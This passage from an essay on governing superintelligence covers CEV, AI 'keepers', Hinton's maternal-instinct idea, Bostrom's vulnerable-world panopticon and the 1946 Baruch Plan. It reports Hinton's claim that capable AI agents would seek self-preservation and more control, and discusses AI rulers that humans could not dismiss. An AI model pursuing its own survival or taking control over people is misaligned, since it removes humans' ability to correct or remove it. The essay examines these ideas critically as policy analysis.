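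He admitted that the programmers would still have great influence, because someone has to define "knew more" and "thought faster", and different definitions might lead to different futures. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that he considered the essay obsolete almost at once, because he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a good one.

### Whether people's wishes would converge

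The extrapolated wishes of billions of people might not agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, says the AI should act where they do agree and leave the rest alone. For example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. This approach works for simple dangers and matters of taste, but it is less helpful for disputes about religion, family size or the treatment of animals, where leaving things alone is itself a choice that one side will oppose.

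People could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80 percent of humanity were selfish at heart, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Arbital suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the builders a veto, and the proposal was meant to avoid giving them special power. A commenter there adds that people would disagree about whose wishes to include. The options include counting everyone now alive, counting everyone who has ever lived, and weighting each person by their present influence.

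Small details of the procedure could decide the result. Arbital discusses a bargaining method, proposed by Bostrom, in which a party chosen at random becomes dictator if the parties cannot agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards cruelty. Suppose 1 percent of the parties sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, any other dictator would create a good future worth 1 to all, and hell is worth −100. Failure to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary party. That is worse than getting nothing, so ordinary parties would do better to give the cruel minority all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted this criticism and said that CEV was probably not a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

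### Why nobody could check the answer

Even if CEV produced an answer, people might be unable to tell whether it was right. Yudkowsky thought that a morally better future would be certain to horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. Present-day inspectors might therefore reject a good result. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine and are dismayed that its plan contains no glorious deaths in battle. Looking at the plan will tempt them to override it, but running it without looking could let a bug destroy them.

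Yudkowsky considered a compromise in which one broad-minded person, the "Last Judge", would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could use the answer to stop the AI but not to adjust its plans. The judge would probably notice a solar system full of paperclips, but a subtle error would be much harder to catch because it might look just like moral progress that the judge was not yet ready to accept. The computer scientist Ernest Davis said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided for itself what was moral.

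Checking would be no easier once the AI was running. Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies. That is a reasonable worry, but withholding the reasoning would leave people with no explanation of decisions that governed their lives. Arbital doesn't recommend CEV for a first advanced AI, which it says should probably do a limited task instead. So CEV is better understood as an ideal for a later stage than as a plan for the systems companies are building now.

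### What machine care could offer

About 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease. If a superintelligence could prevent those deaths, delaying it for a century out of caution would mean some six billion lives lost at the current rate. Supporters of the technology, as Common Dreams reported in November 2026, expect it to help cure diseases, end scarcity and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. Their case is also about freedom. A child who dies of malaria never gets to make choices, and constitutional rights do little for a family in a war zone. They argue that hundreds of millions of people would have far more real choices under the Benevolent Dictator than they have today.

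An AI could design a malaria vaccine at the request of a health ministry and leave people to decide what to do with it, without ruling the world. Much the same is true of cheap energy and better crops. War is different, because keeping the peace means stopping people who want to fight, and human institutions have never managed to do this everywhere. The case for a machine ruler rather than a machine scientist therefore rests mainly on the need for enforcement. Like the case for Goertzel's AI Nanny, it depends on a forecast that human enforcement would fail.

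### Why a kind master is still a master

The republican tradition in political philosophy gives a reason to reject even a successful keeper. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever uses that power. A slave whose owner always lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he acts by his owner's permission and would have no remedy if the owner's mood changed.

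This argument applies directly to the Benevolent Dictator. Its subjects live well because it wants them to, and they could do nothing if it stopped wanting that. The argument doesn't assume that the AI will go wrong, so evidence that the AI is kind does not refute it. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go will find the argument unpersuasive, and may reasonably ask how many deaths from disease are worth accepting to avoid having a master.

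Even if people agreed to be looked after by a machine, their initial consent would not be enough to justify the arrangement. A man who sells himself into slavery still has a master, and children born under the AI would never have agreed to anything. Opinion surveys provide even weaker support. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which future people prefer, and its published results cover 14,866 answers. The respondents chose to take a survey tied to a book about AI, so their preferences are weak evidence of what humanity would accept.

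A right to withdraw consent is a much better answer, because an AI that people could dismiss would be more like a civil servant than a master. In one of Pettit's examples, a person who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and asks him to return it only at a day's notice. If she asks for it sooner and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because she set the terms and can end them.

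People would need to be able to exercise the right to dismiss the AI in practice. If the AI controlled all the weapons and could ignore a vote, they would still depend on it to respect the result. Goertzel's point that a machine has no human tendency to abandon its goals would help only if people could verify what those goals were. People would also need sources of information that the AI did not control, and they would need to be able to live without it. After three generations of machine-run farms and hospitals, dismissing the AI might cause a famine.

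Withdrawing is also harder for one person than for humanity as a whole. Someone could refuse the AI's medicine and move to a place it did not manage, but the ban on rival superintelligence would have to apply there too, because otherwise the first group to leave could build one. If 60 percent of people voted to keep the AI, the other 40 percent would still have to obey the ban, as outvoted citizens in a democracy still have to obey the law. Republicans can accept this if the minority can contest decisions and win a later vote.

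The argument therefore rules out Tegmark's three keepers, because their subjects cannot dismiss them, but not every powerful machine administrator. It is less clear whether it rules out CEV. Yudkowsky saw it as an advantage of CEV that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god, since the AI would act on humanity's own wishes. But those wishes would belong to improved versions of people who existed only in the AI's predictions. Real people who objected could not vote until the AI's procedure introduced direct voting.

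### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, argued at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. According to Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), he said that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, and he did not think people could keep such systems submissive. He chose the maternal model because he said a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected most AIs with this instinct to keep it even if they could remove it, since they would not want people to die.

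Hinton later told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. He explained that evolution had strongly shaped maternal behaviour, so that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. No one has shown how to give an AI an equivalent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to express the idea in mathematics. It reports that when someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." He added that the idea was the only way he could then see for people to coexist with a superintelligence that had its own intentions.

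Critics doubt that the comparison with mothers applies to machines. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine that only simulated care might stop when its incentives changed. The site also questions the idea of maternal instinct, which it says doesn't fit the varied reality of pregnancy and child-rearing well. Thagard's objection shows that developers cannot simply copy the human mechanism, but it doesn't rule out another mechanism that would make an AI reliably protective, which is all Hinton's proposal requires.

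The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li objected to the goal itself. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025) reports her view that humans must remain in control from the beginning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was closer to Hinton's view. He favoured hard-wired guardrails, including empathy, but he also wanted AI to be subservient to humans, which Hinton thought would fail.

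Hinton's comparison also stretches the word "control". A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." By Pettit's standard, babies are almost completely in someone else's power. People accept this because babies cannot yet govern themselves, because the law restrains parents, and because children grow up. If an AI stayed far ahead of humanity, no law would restrain it, and people might never outgrow its care. The proposal would be easier to defend if the AI's task included helping people learn to do without it.

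### Wang's rejection of a "handover"

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the opposite side on 22 November 2026, soon after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, and that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than them in every field. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted technology that would give all humans more agency, and he said it was lazy of people in his industry to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left to solve.

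Wang's objection would apply to a safe and generous keeper as well as a dangerous one, so it is close in spirit to the republican argument. It also puts him in a difficult position, because if nobody can control a vastly superior AI, and people should not let one take over, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build it. Wang did not say this. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he said the path was not inevitable. He noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI laboratories to use the vast majority of their compute to serve people rather than to make AI improve itself.

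That would slow the approach to superintelligence if every laboratory did it, but Wang did not say who would make them. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* observes that he also did not say whether Meta was itself on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with much of the post but, Common Dreams reported, complained that it offered no alternative. His own proposal was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international.

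## Worldwide surveillance by governments in Bostrom's vulnerable world

Someone would have to enforce the halt that Fithian wants, and human governments might do that without a superior machine. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described how far such enforcement might have to go, arguing that some future invention might be so dangerous that civilisation could survive it only if governments could watch everyone on Earth and make one another cooperate. His argument covers all technology, with AI as one case among several.

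### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

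Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imaginary history, it needs only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason. It also could not confiscate all the glass and batteries in the world. If even a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be destroyed.

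Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

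- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

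Penalties that would restrain a racing developer will not deter someone willing to die, so an authority has to stop such a person before they act.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would stabilise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": almost anyone can build a nuclear bomb | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
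| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first survives almost unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that together cause devastation | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, in some cases with stronger policing |
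| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would choose to use it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | Neither directly, though more caution before use could help |

In type 1, the harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilisation. A semi-skilled team of five might not threaten civilisation if they needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but they would if they could spend that year making a germ that could kill billions.

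Bostrom classifies the race to build superintelligence as a type-2a vulnerability because it rewards developers for cutting corners on safety, as in the racing model he developed with Armstrong and Shulman. While only a few companies and states can build a superintelligence, watching every citizen would do little to stop the race. Governments would need power over those developers and over one another, and their inspectors could monitor chips rather than people. But if algorithms improved until anyone could build a dangerous AI on a home computer, AI would become a type-1 vulnerability, and the case for mass surveillance would be much stronger.

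### Why Bostrom settles on policing and global governance

The definition of the hypothesis leaves four ways to escape devastation: restricting technology, changing human motives, making policing far more effective, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two are only of limited promise.

Stopping all technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He prefers narrow limits, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build. But if a dangerous technology will be developed anyway and no defence against it exists, such limits only delay the danger.

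Changing people's motives does little against type 1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many destructive people a black ball would require. Suppose 10,000 people would use it, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the 10,000 to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent.

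That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom argues that a general solution needs both. A state with perfect control over its own citizens could still launch a nuclear first strike. He thinks stronger domestic control might even make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Governments could also all agree to outlaw home-made plagues and still fail to catch the one person making them. A single state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would put every other state in danger. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

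Bostrom says much less about who should hold this power. A strong international institution would meet the requirement, but so would a superpower dominant enough to impose its plan on others in an emergency. He notes that the hypothesis alone doesn't require the means to be fully legitimate. It is therefore a reason to want a powerful authority, but it doesn't include a way for people to choose or remove one.

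### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very effective policing might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, then decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In the few cases where someone ignores repeated warnings, the police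 may make an arrest.

People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, including in most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways such a system could be used.

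Bostrom calculates that if the cost of surveillance fell to around $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not claim that anyone could have built the system at that price in 2019. He adds that the system would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

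Governments might also have to build the surveillance system before anyone had identified the specific threat it would need to stop. A biology laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to turn it into a weapon. Governments might then have only hours or days to respond, but a reliable system would take years to build. Bostrom doubts that governments would cooperate quickly enough once the danger appeared, since decades of obvious nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

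### What false alarms would do to preventive policing

The panopticon would have the same problem with false alarms as Turchin's AI police, but on a far larger scale. Suppose 100 of the world's 8 billion people are dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would catch 99 dangerous people and flag about 8 million innocent ones. A flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 81,000 chance of being dangerous.

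Bostrom thinks it plausible that the undeterrable residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. The next table compares 100 plotters with 8,000, using either one check or two. The second check applies only to people flagged by the first. It is equally accurate, and its errors are independent of the first check's.

| Plotters | Checks | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
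|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 1 | 8 million | 81,000 |
| 100 | Two | 2 | 8,000 | 82 |
| 8,000 | One | 80 | 8 million | 1,010 |
| 8,000 | Two | 159 | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom predicts that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 100 plotters, a single check is about 800 times too inaccurate to meet even that harsh standard. Two checks would meet it only if they were independent, and an officer who watches the same footage as the software will often make the same mistake.

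The harm from a false alarm depends on what the police do next. If an officer spends ten minutes asking someone to turn around and show what is on the table, 8 million alarms take about 1.3 million hours of work. About 170,000 officers could handle that many alarms every day. But if the police imprison everyone the detector flags, 8 million innocent people go to prison. Preventive policing therefore needs slow, careful investigation after each alarm, and a fast weapon might not leave time for it. Bostrom mentions a milder option, in which only people on a list of heightened concern would have to wear tags. Governments would still have to collect enough information about everyone to draw up the list.

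The plotters whom the detector misses matter just as much. Civilisation might survive one or two failures if each plotter can destroy one city, but if any one of them can kill everyone, the police must stop all 100. A detector that catches each plotter with 99 percent probability has only about a 37 percent chance of doing so. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, it would have to catch each one with 99.99 percent probability. Making a detector more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, so the panopticon would be least dependable against weapons that could kill everyone, which are the ones that seem to justify it.

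### How far Bostrom endorses the idea

Bostrom calls his argument a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that other reasons may outweigh. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

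Bostrom deliberately says little about the case against surveillance and world government, and warns readers not to conclude that it is weak. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority leave dissenters nowhere to hide. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become bland and cautious. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. In practice, he suggests starting with limited measures such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

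Some readers have misread the panopticon as a recommendation. Futurism reported that Bostrom "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance". Maxwell Tabarrok criticised it as a plan in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. When a commenter objected, he conceded that some of his wording had been sloppy and that Bostrom's case was only pro tanto (open to being outweighed by other considerations). The misreading is understandable, because Bostrom lists among his policy implications that a general defence against easily made weapons would require worldwide real-time surveillance. He also ends by telling people with influence over policing and global governance that fundamental changes there may be the only general solution. He stops short of advocating the panopticon, but he wants people to take it seriously.

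### Whether the world is vulnerable at all

The hypothesis may be false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the hypothesis, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also worried that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers say they make bad law.

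The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steadily growing danger, but weak evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had long experience with naval weapons, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Past records of explosives would have supported him. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would rarely see a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, they might be able to set the whole surface burning with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has not checked the calculation in detail, so the example shows only how such a danger could stay hidden.

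Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that, even without stronger policing or governance, people are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He thinks many technologists assume a friendly world without arguing for it. But he also admits that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Hanson's worry therefore still has some force, since a government could use an untestable danger to justify almost any amount of surveillance. A government should have to identify a particular dangerous technology before it demands such surveillance, although for some technologies the warning would then come too late.

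### Whether surveillance would be the greater danger

A system that can watch everyone could itself cause a catastrophe by enabling a lasting tyranny. Nobody knows the probability of that, or of the disasters the system is meant to prevent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an easily made weapon devastates civilisation, and the system would halve it. If building the system also creates more than a 5 percent chance of an equally bad tyranny, people would be safer without it.

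Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, and showing each official only the information they need. But he admits that this design might fail in practice, or that a well-run system might inspire others to build versions without its safeguards. The tags and cameras would also work equally well against a peaceful protest with 40 percent support, which is a problem for his claim that the argument supports only the power to stop what nearly everyone opposes.

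Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution and suspects that there are others, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plots and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised at how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done, given how much they know about individuals. Most existing surveillance has little outside oversight and rarely divides the work among people with different motives, which he finds encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. The comparison with Apple is limited, because its customers can buy another phone and courts and legislatures can restrain it, while people under a worldwide system could not leave and might have no higher authority to appeal to.

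### Whether defences could do the work

Vaccines, filters and secure software might make dangerous technologies survivable without universal surveillance. Nielsen points out that the harm a technology does depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Bostrom supports the same approach under the name "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen notes that it overlaps with the programme of the software developer Vitalik Buterin.

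Bostrom doubts that defence would always be enough, because attackers might keep the advantage with some weapons however far technology advanced. Nuclear weapons may already be an example. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because it benefits people who have not paid for it, and he suggests that governments might tax AI companies for the dangers they create. Neither point shows that defence will fail against any particular threat. Where defence works, it is better than the panopticon, because a vaccine against an engineered germ protects people without anyone having to identify who made the germ.

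### Tegmark's "1984" scenario

The surveillance state in Tegmark's "1984" scenario resembles a panopticon for monitoring AI research. Conn describes its ban as permanent, so the result for AI is much the same as under the Gatekeeper, except that people enforce the ban.

Bostrom's panopticon would forbid less than the state in "1984", which forbids the research itself. It is meant to stop destructive acts so that science and technology can safely continue. Research is also harder to recognise than bomb-making. Someone training a forbidden AI and someone training a permitted one may both spend the day typing code, so the false-alarm rate could easily be higher than in the example above.

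Human enforcement makes the ban harder to maintain because officials can take bribes, exempt their own laboratories or change their minds. If the chance that they would abandon the ban were only 1 percent each year, it would more likely than not end within 70 years. That would be a serious weakness if humanity's survival depended on the ban, but human enforcement would also make the ban easier to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

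This advantage shrinks as machines take over the work. No government could employ enough people to watch 8 billion video feeds, so Bostrom assigns the first stage to AI. He also warns that a highly centralised AI police force could suppress any resistance, and that robots could replace the workers rulers now depend on. Police and soldiers have helped bring down many governments by refusing orders, and a state that automated its police would depend on fewer people who could refuse.

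## International ownership of atomic technology in the Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments could also stop a dangerous technology by owning the materials and factories it needs, which would require much less surveillance of ordinary people. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own the materials and factories needed for atomic energy everywhere, including on American soil. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed for the task, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It is one of the few times a great power has formally proposed a world gatekeeper for a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and the negotiations had effectively failed by the end of the year.

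### Why the consultants did not rely on inspection

The plan began as a report for the State Department. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee chaired by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants to work out a proposal. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power project, chaired the consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the others the physics and did most of the drafting. The consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two chairmen.

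Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that a simple ban on bombs would not work, because peaceful atomic energy and bombs require much of the same work. A country that promised to make only reactor fuel could switch to making bombs, and its neighbours would have only its word that it had not.

The consultants unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not solve this problem. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were checking, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of. An agency that only inspected would fall behind, and few talented scientists would want such an "immense and dreary task". A single plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question employees of every rank. Some governments would obstruct, bribe or threaten the inspectors, or be accused of doing so.

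National rivalry worried the consultants more than any of these practical difficulties. If every country ran its own uranium plants, each would fear that the others were preparing to cheat, and so would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

They therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations and give it to an international agency. Anyone else who did this work would be breaking the rules, so an inspector who found an unauthorised separation plant would not have to work out whether its owners meant to make fuel or bombs. The agency would also do its own research, which would keep its knowledge up to date and attract better scientists than policing alone could.

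### What the authority would own, license and inspect

The consultants named this agency the Atomic Development Authority. According to the Atomic Archive text of the report, the Authority's first task would be to take complete control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would own or lease every useful deposit and keep searching for new ones. It would also run the plants that made material for bombs, and only it could lawfully do research on atomic explosives. Countries could operate less dangerous facilities, such as research reactors, which the Authority would license and inspect.

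The line between dangerous and safe work depended partly on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a Centre for the Governance of AI study of the episode, calls this a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out. Other scientists criticised it as soon as the report became public, and Baruch told the Commission that the public seemed to have overestimated it. Without denaturing, many more reactors would have needed the strictest controls.

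The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would have a clear warning and facilities of their own. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to make a bomb from nothing, but 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, or less if it had also prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have given the world time to respond to a violation, but could not have made bombs impossible.

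Under the same arrangement, states could have ended the Authority by taking back the plants. The Authority would therefore have been much easier to remove than Tegmark's Gatekeeper, although removing it would probably have restarted the arms race.

Baruch changed the consultants' plan before he presented it, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan five days later.

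| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority runs them | The Authority controls supplies but leaves more of the work to private industry | Countries keep them |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce | Countries keep them |
| Oversight | Inspection, which ownership makes simpler | Much the same | A UN committee under the Security Council |
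| Punishment | Countries respond to clear warning signs | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up late in the transition, with their fate left open | Disposed of once the control system works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch wanted penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers on the Security Council could veto these penalties, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic treaty. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that mainstream American newspapers liked the plan, while delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

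The veto clause probably mattered less than Baruch thought. If a great power had seized a plant and started making bombs, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that other countries could make that threat without the Security Council's approval. But Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was crucial that he had little room to compromise on it. Under an AI treaty, a threat of war would likewise be the only real sanction against any member strong enough to ignore the other penalties.

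### Why neither side would go first

The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of uranium and thorium near the beginning. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted to know and then abandoned the process after giving up very little. The consultants had already offered similar reassurance, saying in the Atomic Archive text that the United States would be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons if the plan broke down at any time during the transition.

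Wallace said the Soviet Union held only two cards in the negotiations: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months and then trust a control system that the Soviet Union could block in the Security Council. American leaders found this unacceptable, partly because they were counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

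The more a country risks by making its concessions first, the more it must trust the other side. To use invented numbers, suppose a country gains 10 from a completed agreement but loses 30 if it concedes first and the other side then walks away. Going first is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 75 percent likely to complete the deal. If both sides could divide their concessions into small matching steps, so that neither ever risked more than 3, a chance of about 23 percent would be enough.

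The American and Soviet concessions of 1946 were hard to match because they were not equally reversible. If the deal had collapsed, the Soviet Union could not have taken back the information it had revealed, while American engineers would still have known how to replace the bombs the United States had given up.

Soviet secrecy also had a military purpose. Several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. American planners had trouble choosing targets because they knew little about Soviet facilities, and inspectors would have located many of those facilities for them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

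### The vote of December 1946 and its aftermath

In December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Participants saw the abstentions as an effective veto, since atomic energy control could achieve little without Soviet participation. Talks continued, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by the end of 1964.

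The International Atomic Energy Agency, which some people now want to copy for AI, began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than the Authority would have had. It relies on inspection, according to a history of the report by Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The consultants had expected inspection to fail if used alone. Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than could have built them, so the consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspection as a way to slow proliferation. But their goal was the harder one of a world in which no country had the bomb, and inspection has not achieved that.

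### Whether the offer was sincere

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Americans' sincerity about international control varied by person and over time. The consultants believed their plan could work. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let it go forward, but by the middle of the year he had decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union, and his administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Byrnes set up the original committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Baruch altered the report partly because he refused to be its "messenger boy", and he was content with no deal because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

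The Soviet side was no more committed. Stalin fully supported a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb project. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

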